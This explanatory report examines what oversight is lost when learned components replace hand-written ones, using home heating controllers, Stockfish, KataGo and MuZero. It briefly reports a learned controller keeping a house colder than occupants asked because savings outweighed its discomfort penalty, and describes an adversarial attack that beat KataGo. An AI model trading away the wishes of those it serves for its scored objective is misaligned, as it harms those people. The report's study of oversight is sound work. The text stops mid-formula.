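# What oversight is lost when AI systems replace hand-engineered components with learned ones

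## What hand-engineered components let people see, limit and check

A hand-engineered component is a part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose behaviour people wrote down, such as a rule, an equation or a method for searching through possible moves. Early AI systems consisted largely of such components. In a successor system, a later system for the same task, a component that a computer has fitted to data replaces the hand-engineered one. Engineers build successor systems because they usually perform better. But because one person had written the old component down, another could read what it was computing, limit it, or check it against a document that stated what it should do. Designers did not always plan for these uses.

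### Designed parts and learned parts

A heating controller is small enough to show the usual parts clearly. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The more conventional one takes in a few *features*, which are properties of the situation that a designer has chosen as relevant. Here they are the indoor temperature, the power going to the heat pump, and the forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. Its *world model*, the part that predicts what follows from an action, estimates how warm the house will be if the heat pump runs at a given power. An *evaluation function* scores each predicted outcome, in this case as a cost in dollars. It adds the price of electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, to a charge for every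 degree and hour away from the temperature the occupants wanted. A *search procedure* looks for the plan with the best score over the next 24 hours. The controller carries out the first hour of that plan and then plans again. Chess programs have similar parts, and Stockfish, one of the strongest, for years scored positions with terms that its programmers had named.

A *neural network* can take over any of these jobs. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody decides what a given weight stands for, and finding out afterwards is a research problem. Some engineers replace one part and keep the others. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learned its world model but still searches. Others build an end-to-end system, which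 they train as a whole from raw input to final output, with or without readable stages in between. Tesla took this approach when it rewrote its driving software.

Learned components have replaced hand-engineered ones mainly because they perform better. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts that neural networks were already beating expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, at reading handwritten digits in the 1990s. Today's chatbots use none of the grammar parsers and logical forms that occupied so much AI research in the late twentieth century. Learned components can also take less labour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists among the attractions of learned control that nobody has to build and maintain a validated physics model for each building. In Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues estimated that the control work for a new house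 took about five days for the conventional controller and two for the learned one. The energy savings were 18.1% and 20.9% respectively, a difference well within the noise.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that is the best-known account of this history, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have beaten methods that build in what people know about the task. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve. That knowledge helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a rival method that relies on scale overtakes it. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding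 of the game. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. Statistical speech recognisers beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Readers often think Sutton's essay claims more than it does. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) connects it with the popular belief that scale is all anyone needs, and rejects that belief. Sutton accepted that knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thought they tend to in practice. His two winning methods are learning and search, and people write search procedures by hand, so he was not arguing against everything hand-written. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts his lesson but distinguishes what builders know from what a system works on. The builders of a protein-folding system may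 need to know less and less about proteins, but the system still gains from working on proteins alone.

The main objection came about a week after the essay, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that human design had moved rather than disappeared. Convolutional networks, then the standard tool for labelling images, work because people built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and they assemble and label the examples, which Brooks regarded as another way of building in knowledge. He wanted the field to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for tables, graphs, molecules and other structured data, and found a similar shift. Where the general model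 fell short, researchers restored the missing structure with extra modules or special tokens, so specialisation was "relocated rather than eliminated".

Results since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton on performance. Brooks's point is less reassuring about oversight than it might seem. A labelled training set contains a great deal of human judgment, but nobody can look in it to see why the running system has just acted as it did, or edit an entry to change its next action.

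### Three kinds of oversight hook

An oversight hook is a place in a system where people can inspect, constrain or verify what it does. A simple thermostat turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. The room temperature and the two thresholds are *inspection points*, places where a person can read a quantity whose meaning is known. If the house is cold, a person can tell from the dial whether the setting is wrong or the boiler is broken.

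A *constraint point* is a place where a person can set a limit that the system stays within. Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures*, a help page for its Nest thermostats, describes one. If the house gets too cold, the heating comes on to keep the pipes from freezing, even if the owner has switched the thermostat off. The owner can change the limit or disable it.

A *verification point* is a place where people can test whether a part meets a written specification, or prove that it does. Suppose the specification requires the thermostat to call for heat whenever the room is below 19 °C. Anyone can confirm that the thermostat meets this requirement at every possible temperature by reading its rule.

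In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) simulated a learned controller that could take the rule's place. It had learned a building's thermal behaviour from records and chose its setpoints, or target temperatures, by trying out random plans. They ran the same day ten times with identical weather and occupancy. At the same moment of the day, the controller had more than a 10% chance each of choosing 15 °C and 22 °C. People could still read the setpoint, but they could not read the reason for it or say in advance what the controller would do in a cold room.

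Engineers can restore some of this. An and colleagues recorded the controller's most frequent choice in each of many situations and fitted a decision tree to those choices, a branching series of comparisons that ends in a setpoint. Each ending covers a block of conditions, so a program can check every ending against a written rule. The setpoint must be above the room temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. All 599 endings passed for Pittsburgh, but 88 of the 1,646 for Tucson broke the cold-room rule, and the researchers replaced those setpoints with the middle of the comfort range. The check guarantees only the direction of the setpoint. The researchers could only estimate the probability that a comfortable room would stay comfortable, which they put at about 95%.

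Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, kept the neural network and proved after training that a home which starts within its limits stays within them. The proof uses a bound on how sharply the network's output can change when its inputs change. It covers only one of their two controllers, and the 27.6% energy saving they report comes from the other.

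Whether the limits remain depends on where the learned part sits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several positions, including choosing setpoints for an existing controller and replacing that controller. The existing controller still applies its limits when a network only chooses setpoints, but engineers have to add new limits when the network drives the valve directly. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, added a *runtime check*, a separate part that tests each proposed action and can block or replace it. Their check lets a hotel's cooling valves move by at most ten percentage points every five minutes, and training the network cannot change the check. So far the controller has run only in shadow mode, which means that the system logs its commands but never executes them.

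Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this point about trials in two commercial buildings, where the learned controller could guarantee limits on its own actions but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within bounds. If it found no safe action, it handed control back to the old rules. A penalty in the evaluation function is weaker still, because the system can accept the penalty in exchange for a gain elsewhere. On a cold day in Indiana, a learned controller kept a house one to two degrees below what the occupants had asked for, because the energy savings outweighed the penalty its designers had set for discomfort.

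### Side readouts and binding intermediates

Some readable quantities do not affect what the system does. The hotel system contains a forecaster that predicts temperatures every five minutes, and staff can compare its forecasts with what happened. But the valve controller does not currently use the forecasts, so overwriting one would not change the valve command. The forecast is a *side readout*, a readable output that the decision does not depend on. A Nest thermostat, by contrast, learns a temperature schedule from its owner's adjustments. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that the owner can edit that schedule or switch the learning off. Because the heating follows the schedule, the schedule is a *binding intermediate*, a readable quantity that the decision has to pass through, so that changing it changes the decision.

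The learned controller in Indiana had a less obvious one. It predicted the indoor temperature with an equation whose form people had written and whose constants it learned. In simplified notation:

$$C \times \text{rate of warming} = H_{\text{fabric}} + H_{\text{outdoors}} + H_{\text{heating}} + A \times S$$

On the left, *C* is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The terms on the right are the heat arriving from the fabric of the building, from outdoors, from the heating equipment and from the sun. Each of the first two is a temperature difference divided by a resistance to heat flow. The solar term multiplies the strength of the sunshine, *S*, by a constant, *A*, called the effective solar area. Over the month, the learning process made *A* negative, so in the model sunshine cooled the house. Anyone who knows what *A* means can see the mistake, and since every plan depended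 on this equation, correcting the number could have changed the plans. A neural network in the equation's place could have contained the same error without any single number that showed it.

### When a hook counts as lost

A means of oversight is lost only if it existed and worked in the older system, somebody used it, and nothing in the new system does the same job.

A limit that exists only on paper does not give people control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes trials in which a learned controller kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based one did. Both sometimes broke the limits because people had set them too tight. Replacing hand-written rules with a learned controller loses no control over a limit that the rules could not keep either.

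Use is harder to establish, because it often leaves no record. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company got less control over the plant than it had expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems by a smell or a change of sound as they walked around, and now they were sitting at screens. Probably no drawing of the plant listed those walks as an inspection point.

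People can keep their ability to limit a system when a learned component replaces hand-written rules. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller that runs the cooling in several Google data centres. The controller checks its actions against limits that the operators wrote, the local control system checks them again on arrival, and the operators can go back to the old rules at any time. The old rules also let an operator trace each action to a line of written logic, but the article describes no equivalent for the learned controller.

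A hook can also work correctly while the system is dangerous. Shaw retells an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables unchanged after a fault. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the program left the valve open, as the programmers intended, and the reactor overheated. Shaw also describes how the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file in July 2024 that disrupted 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code in February but had not validated the data as carefully.

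### Capability penalty

Keeping a hook may reduce performance or require more compute or data. This loss or extra requirement, when it results from engineers keeping some structure, is the *capability penalty*. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on what developers give up to make AI systems behave as intended, separates lost performance from development effort and from delay before release. The capability penalty includes lost performance and the part of development effort that goes to compute and data, but not salaries or delay. Gamble and Gao acknowledge such a penalty but don't quantify it. For safety, they held their controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used and accepted smaller savings, which still came to about 30%. The penalty can also be zero or negative. In simulation, An and colleagues' readable tree saved more energy than the best black-box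 controller they compared it with, an advantage they attribute to removing the randomness from its choices. Measuring the penalty fairly requires two systems that differ only in the structure at issue, and such pairs are rare.

### The cases

| Case | Designed part that learning replaced | Kind of hook it carried |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Named terms in the evaluation function | Inspection |
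| AlphaZero and MuZero | Hand-written game knowledge, then the coded rules used for planning | Inspection, verification |
| Protein structure and weather forecasting | Physical laws written as equations | Inspection, constraint |
| Control software | Written control rules, with limits traced to requirements | Constraint, verification |
| Self-driving cars | Coded driving rules and the stages between camera and steering | Inspection, constraint, verification |
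| Language models | Hand-built workflows with separate steps | Inspection, constraint |
| Networks designed to be readable | Named features and concepts between input and output | Inspection, constraint |

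## Chess engines: named evaluation terms and explicit search

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Like the heating controller in Indiana, it usually has an evaluation function and a search procedure. In chess, the evaluation function scores positions and the search procedure tries out moves and replies. Programmers used to write both by hand. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop, replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network between 2020 and 2023 but kept its search. Some newer chess programs have neither a hand-written evaluation nor a search procedure.

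### A score made of named terms

The hand-written version, which Stockfish's developers call the *classical evaluation*, was a sum of many terms. A University of Vermont course page reproduces the middlegame part, which has terms for piece values, the squares the pieces stand on, pawn structure, mobility (how many squares the pieces can reach), threats to enemy pieces, space and king safety. For nearly every term, the program calculated a value for White and subtracted the value for Black, so a positive score favoured White.

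A feature can matter more at one stage of the game than at another. An exposed king is a serious problem while the queens are on the board and often an asset once they are gone. Most terms therefore had two values, and the program blended the two totals as the game went on, a method that the Chess Programming Wiki lists as *tapered evaluation*:

$$\text{score} = w \times M + (1 - w) \times E$$

Here *M* is the middlegame total, *E* is the endgame total, and *w* falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. The constants in the terms were plain numbers in a file. In *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, a copy of Stockfish's source code, a knight with no useful square to move to lowers its owner's score by 62 internal units in the middlegame and 79 in the endgame. With two such squares, the penalty drops to 12 and 31.

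The printout below, from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), shows what a person could do with this. The site tests new versions of Stockfish and reprints the developers' notes. In the position evaluated, each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. The figures are White's value minus Black's, in pawns. The fourth row combines four rows of the original.

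| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance between piece types | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawn structure | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | +0.06 | −0.26 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable (chances of converting a lead) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
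| Total, after rounding | −1.03 | −2.14 |

A club player can see from this that Black is about a pawn ahead. White's pieces have more freedom, but Black's passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop on their way to promotion, almost cancel that out. Nearly all the pieces are still on the board, so *w* is close to 1. If *w* is 0.98, for example, the formula gives −1.05. The engine's figure was −1.00, which includes small adjustments that the formula leaves out.

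Suppose the player halves the passed-pawn weight because they think the engine overvalues passed pawns. The middlegame total becomes about −0.64, the endgame total −1.73 and the blended score −0.66. The mobility and threat rows don't change. The player also knows, before running any games, that every position without passed pawns will keep exactly the same score. Like the discomfort penalty in the Indiana house, though, the new weight sets no limit.

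People could also test a single term. They could set up a position with a trapped knight and compare the printed penalty with the constants in the file. They could also swap the colours and turn the board round, after which the value in each row should stay the same size but change sign. The developers tested separately whether the term helped the engine win games, using Fishtest, their system for playing thousands of games with and without a proposed change.

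The names made the evaluation function look more transparent than it was. In the same source file, the weight for a piece attacking the squares around the enemy king is 76 for a knight and 14 for a queen. The lower weight doesn't mean the queen is a less dangerous attacker, because the weights were set by tuning and the function also scores the queen's threats under other terms, such as the checks it can safely give. The Chess Programming Wiki warns that keeping features independent is hard and that hidden dependencies make such a function difficult to maintain.

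### The network that replaced the terms

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a second evaluation function, an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, which programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) had introduced. Its inputs were basic facts about which pieces stand where. A typical move changes only a few of those facts, so the program adjusts only the affected sums in the first layer, and the network runs fast on an ordinary processor. The developers trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. According to Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, those scores came from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge, so the network learned indirectly from the old evaluation terms.

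The strength of chess players and engines is measured in Elo points. A difference of *d* points corresponds to this expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In the first large test, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the classical version, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo. The lead later grew to roughly 250 Elo, which corresponds to a score of about 81%.

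For the position in the table, the classical evaluation put Black ahead by 1.00, but the 2021 printout shows that the network put White ahead by 1.54. The printout splits the network's score into a "material" part worth 0.57 to Black and a "positional" part worth 2.12 to White, with no breakdown of the positional part.

The program could give another clue to its evaluation by removing each piece in turn, scoring the position without it, and putting it back. By this measure White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. A strong player could guess at the reason from the position of White's queen, deep in Black's camp. But the program calculated these piece values separately, and only when a user asked for them.

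The developers kept the classical code for five releases and deleted it in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reprints their reasons. They had hoped the old code would supply ideas for the network or the search, but it had not. It made up roughly 25% of Stockfish and needed maintenance. The engine still used it only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the game, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the version without it was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo. A 2.35 Elo loss lowers the expected score in an even match from 50% to 49.7%.

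In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion on the Stockfish project's pages, one participant argued that the removal had failed the standard Stockfish normally applies to proposals for simpler code. Another replied that a second, smaller network already did the classical code's remaining job and gained more Elo.

### Who missed the old evaluation

In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, Marek Soszynski (2023) asked what unticking the "Use NNUE" box now did. Another user answered that the option no longer existed. The developer of ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish, then called the removal a very bad idea. The classical evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched the ones in strategy books, and people could switch them on or off to get a sparring partner with human weaknesses. They could also compare its score with the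 network's to see where ordinary chess understanding stopped being enough. The developer thought Stockfish's remaining handicap mode just made random errors.

By the end of the month the same developer, who posts as amchess (2023), was complaining that most chess programmers had no interest in helping human players improve. Another forum member agreed that there was room for weaker and more customisable engines, but wrote, "It is just not the goal of Stockfish to be that engine." Older versions of Stockfish remained available, and ShashChess would keep the classical evaluation.

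Both sides had a point, but they were arguing about the table of terms as a teaching tool. The table had been nearly useless for explaining why Stockfish chose its moves since users switched to the network. In 2022, it mostly showed how a different, weaker engine evaluated positions. Until July 2023, users could still make that weaker engine play, with every term in use.

Learned components have since restored part of what the objectors wanted. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a network that predicts the move a person of a given rating would play. It matched the human move in a record 57.1% of positions from online blitz games. Such a network is a far more human sparring partner than an engine that makes random errors, but it still has no setting for king safety.

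### What the current printout contains

Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the reference page for its text commands, showed the evaluation printout as of late 2025. The printout listed the remove-and-replace piece values and eight rows of network output, each split into material and positional parts. The number of pieces left on the board determines which row the program uses. For the starting position, that row read 0.00 for material and +0.10 for position. The page warns that the evaluation is very rough because it involves no search.

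In April 2026 the developers dropped the piece values, leaving the network's own output and the total, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026). More detail would not necessarily help. In the forum thread *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?*, a programmer offers a modified Stockfish that prints every stage of the network's calculation, but says the output is not enough to understand the evaluation in detail.

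The total score has become easier to interpret in one respect, because anyone can now check its meaning against game results. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. The network's scores depend less on material, so the developers tied the scale to results instead. According to Stockfish's FAQ, 1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, based on games Stockfish played against an equally strong copy of itself.

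Hand-written chess knowledge has also returned, now as input to the network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes new inputs that encode which pieces attack which others. They gained about 14 Elo on one type of processor. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns. People choose these relationships, much as they once chose the evaluation terms. But the old "Threats" row showed how much the threats in a position were worth, while the network combines the new inputs into its sums without showing a separate value for threats.

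In May 2026 the developers removed the small network that had replaced the classical code, even though removing it failed two of their tests for loss of strength. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), they did so because it was one more network to train and maintain, and it judged positions less well. In one test game the engine seemed to misjudge a *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side cannot be broken down. The developers could trace the mistake to a hand-written rule that sent every position with a large material difference to the small network, but they could not identify what in that network got the fortress wrong. Six days after removing the network, they deleted a simple piece count that this arrangement had needed, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944* (2026).

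### What a search tree shows

Stockfish's search is still hand-written. The program builds a tree of possible lines by trying its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, and it scores the position at the end of each line. It chooses a move by *minimax*, which assumes that White plays for the highest score available and Black for the lowest.

In an example on the command reference page, Stockfish searched twelve half-moves deep from the starting position, examined 41,207 positions and scored White's advantage at 0.38. It also printed the line behind that score, 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.Nc3 dxe4 4.Nxe4. An analyst who thinks Black has a better third move can play it on the board and see how the score changes. The line is a binding intermediate because the engine plays the first move of its best line. If a line with a different first move scored highest, the engine would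 play that move instead.

Users can also stop the search at a chosen depth, time or number of positions, and can restrict the engine to only the moves they list. They can ask it to show several alternative lines.

People can also check the search tree, because the rules of chess are exact. After 1.g4 e5 2.f3, Stockfish reports mate in one, and anyone can confirm that moving the queen to h4 is checkmate. A longer forced mate takes more work to check, but it can still be done by trying every legal reply. Near the end of a game, Stockfish can look up positions in *tablebases*, databases of solved positions with few pieces. A score of 199.50 means that it has found a forced route, 50 half-moves long, to a position that the tablebase lists as won. Developers can also test the code that generates legal moves. There are exactly 4,865,609 legal sequences of five half-moves from the starting position,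 so a program that counts any other number has a bug.

The depth figure is less informative than it looks because Stockfish's search is far from complete. A complete search to depth 9 would find any mate in five, but Stockfish discards more than 90% of the moves so that it can follow the rest further. According to the FAQ, this makes it miss some short mates until the depth is high. A user can check a mate that Stockfish reports, but learns much less when it reports none at depth 30.

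No one can read the whole search tree. On the largest machines, Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions per second, so people see a summary that shows the line of play the engine predicts. To learn why the last position in that line is good, they would have to examine the network that evaluated it.

Keeping the search requires more computation but does not weaken play. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, its open-source counterpart. Both normally use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores the lines of play that look promising more than others, but the researchers also entered them with the search switched off.

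| Program | Network picks the move directly | Network scores each next position | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added more than 400 Elo to the better searchless version of each program. Keeping search therefore increases capability, measured by playing strength, if there is enough compute for several hundred network evaluations per move. This is probably the main reason the search tree has survived in competitive engines while the named terms have not, and nobody had to defend it on grounds of oversight.

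### Chess without a tree

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in the positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict these scores. The largest had 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. Hand-written rules still supply the list of legal moves.

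The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs its rating was 2299. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs keep playing, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the training data, reached 2713 against programs.

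The network had trouble finishing games from winning positions. The training data recorded Stockfish's score for every forced mate as 100%, whether the mate took two moves or twelve, so the scores didn't distinguish quick mates from slow ones. The network could play toward one mate, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. In one game it could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five, and nothing ensured that it would complete that mate.

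The researchers fixed this by bringing search back. When the network gave each of its top five moves an estimated chance of winning above 99%, they checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's choice among the five. They also added a fix for draws by repetition. The network's only input was the current position, so it could not detect that a position had already occurred twice. A hand-written check identified moves that would complete a repetition and set their estimated chance of winning to 50%.

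These repairs show roughly what is lost when the search tree is removed. An engine that finds a forced mate by searching also finds its length and can count down the moves. The network produced only a number close to 100%, which could mean a forced mate or just a very good position. It could not show the opponent's expected reply, and it had no depth setting to raise in a difficult position. Other systems can provide lines in other forms, such as a language model's written reasoning, but Ruoss's network provided none.

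Searchless networks have improved since. Monroe and colleagues trained one with 191 million parameters, based on Leela Chess Zero, that picks a move in a single pass. It was rated 2374 in a tournament where Ruoss's largest network was rated 2299, and it needed about a fiftieth as much computation per move as Ruoss's. Ratings in engine tournaments go much higher, but on a different scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, as of April.

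"Grandmaster level" is also generous. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The only other record they found was a five-game exhibition, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network without search won every game against a player rated above 2100.

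### Looking for concepts inside the network

When a network does not output the reasons for its evaluation, researchers may be able to find them inside it. Thomas McGrath and colleagues tried this in 2022 with AlphaZero, which had not been given any named terms. They fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a known quantity from the activity inside the network. As Monroe and colleagues recount, the probes identified chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned. Many of the quantities came from an older Stockfish's classical evaluation, such as its scores for king safety and mobility, so the hand-written terms also helped researchers interpret a learned network.

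To find concepts that were not in the dictionary, Lisa Schut and colleagues compared lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the two. Four grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how well this would work in general. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess players usually do, and nobody could give them a written definition of the concept.

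In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the part of a Leela network that proposes moves, to test whether a network without explicit search might still look ahead. In positions chosen because they had one clear best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. When the researchers altered the activity connected with that later move, the network's immediate choice got worse. This second experiment matters more because it shows that the choice depended on information about the later move. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead varies widely between positions.

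On its own, a successful probe shows that researchers can extract a quantity from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. A probe also finds only what researchers thought to look for. McGrath's probes could confirm that AlphaZero represented king safety, but they could not identify what else went into its evaluations.

Evidence that the network looks ahead is not enough to predict what it will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues summarise how this happens on puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers often find that move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. Weakening this preference for safety restored most of the winning moves that had been replaced. In the larger network that Miłosz and colleagues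 used, the correct move ranked second in 71% of the puzzles that the network failed.

Someone who read the middle layers of such a network would have seen the winning move and wrongly predicted that the network would play it. Stockfish's printed line does not have this problem, because the engine plays the move its search ranks highest.

Another approach is to design the network to be easier to interpret. Earlier chess transformers mixed information from the whole board or arranged the squares in a line. Monroe and colleagues gave each of the 64 squares its own place in the network and added a component that adapts to how the pieces move. They also trained a second network to break Maia-3's activity down into 8,192 features. Many correspond to familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, and respond most strongly on the squares involved.

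The design added over 100 Elo to Leela with search, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish to win several online tournaments. But the features came from Maia-3, which predicts human moves, not from the network that won the tournaments. The researchers call the interpretability results preliminary. Unlike the rows in Stockfish's old table, the features got their names afterwards, from people looking at examples, and do not add up to a score.

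### The blind spot in Go

Programs that play the board game Go show that much about an engine can stay hidden even when people can read its search. In Go, players capture a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above human level and combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat it. The attacker won without playing good Go. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

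The attack still worked when KataGo's search used 10 million visits per move. Searching deeper only helps if the search reaches the capture. Until then, it relies on the network's evaluation of the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

Researchers found this flaw by attacking KataGo, not by inspecting it. People could already see KataGo's estimated chance of winning and its expected lines of play, but both were wrong in these positions. The researchers examined the network's internal activity on ring-shaped groups only after they knew from the attack where to look. This is hardly a case of lost oversight, because earlier Go programs with hand-written knowledge were much weaker and offered no reliable check to lose. It better illustrates the problem with relying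 on a score and a line of moves as the only means of inspection.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained networks. The researchers trained their attacker further against the December 2023 network, and it won 65% of the games. The developer then added positions from that attack as well, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. These rates are lower than against the original network, so the extra training made KataGo harder to beat this way, but it did not teach KataGo to judge such groups in general. Each new attack used a slightly different shape inside the ring, and a human player can handle all of them easily.

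## From known rules to a learned world model: AlphaZero and MuZero

KataGo misjudged rings of stones, but it never got the rules of Go wrong, because its developers had written them into the program. AlphaZero's developers had done the same, and those rules were its world model. People could read and test them, and use them to check any line of play the program searched. AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a world model from experience. It plays board games as well as AlphaZero and can also learn tasks for which nobody has written down the rules.

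### Three uses of the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three places where AlphaZero's search relies on the rules and explains what MuZero does in each.

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The next position | The rules code computes it exactly | A network turns one list of numbers, the *hidden state*, into another |
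| The legal moves | The rules code rules out illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The program rules out illegal moves only in the current position. Further down, the network has learned to give them low probabilities |
| The end of the game | The search stops and uses the true result | The search can continue past the end, and the network should keep predicting the same result |

MuZero still never plays an illegal move in a board game, because the game supplies the legal moves for the current position. When it plans beyond that position, however, its search is no longer restricted to legal moves.

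The rules code could also be checked for errors. Counting the legal sequences of five half-moves, which tests Stockfish's move generator, would test AlphaZero's chess code equally well. MuZero's network gives every move a probability instead of listing the legal moves, so it has no such list to count. A low probability can mean that the move is illegal or just that it is bad.

### Three learned functions

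MuZero's network has three parts. The *representation function*, *h*, turns what the program has observed into a hidden state. In Go the input is the last eight board positions, and in an Atari video game it is the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them. The *dynamics function*, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward, such as points scored. The *prediction function*, *f*, takes a hidden state and returns a *policy*, which is a probability for each action, and a *value*, which is the result the program expects from there:

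$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Here *o* stands for observations, *a* for actions, *s* for hidden states, *r* for predicted rewards, *p* for policies and *v* for values. The superscript is the number of steps into the imagined future. The search applies *h* once to the current position, then uses *g* and *f* to add one new state to the tree in each simulation. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

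To train the network, the computer takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs *g* forward for five steps along the actions actually played, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, is:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

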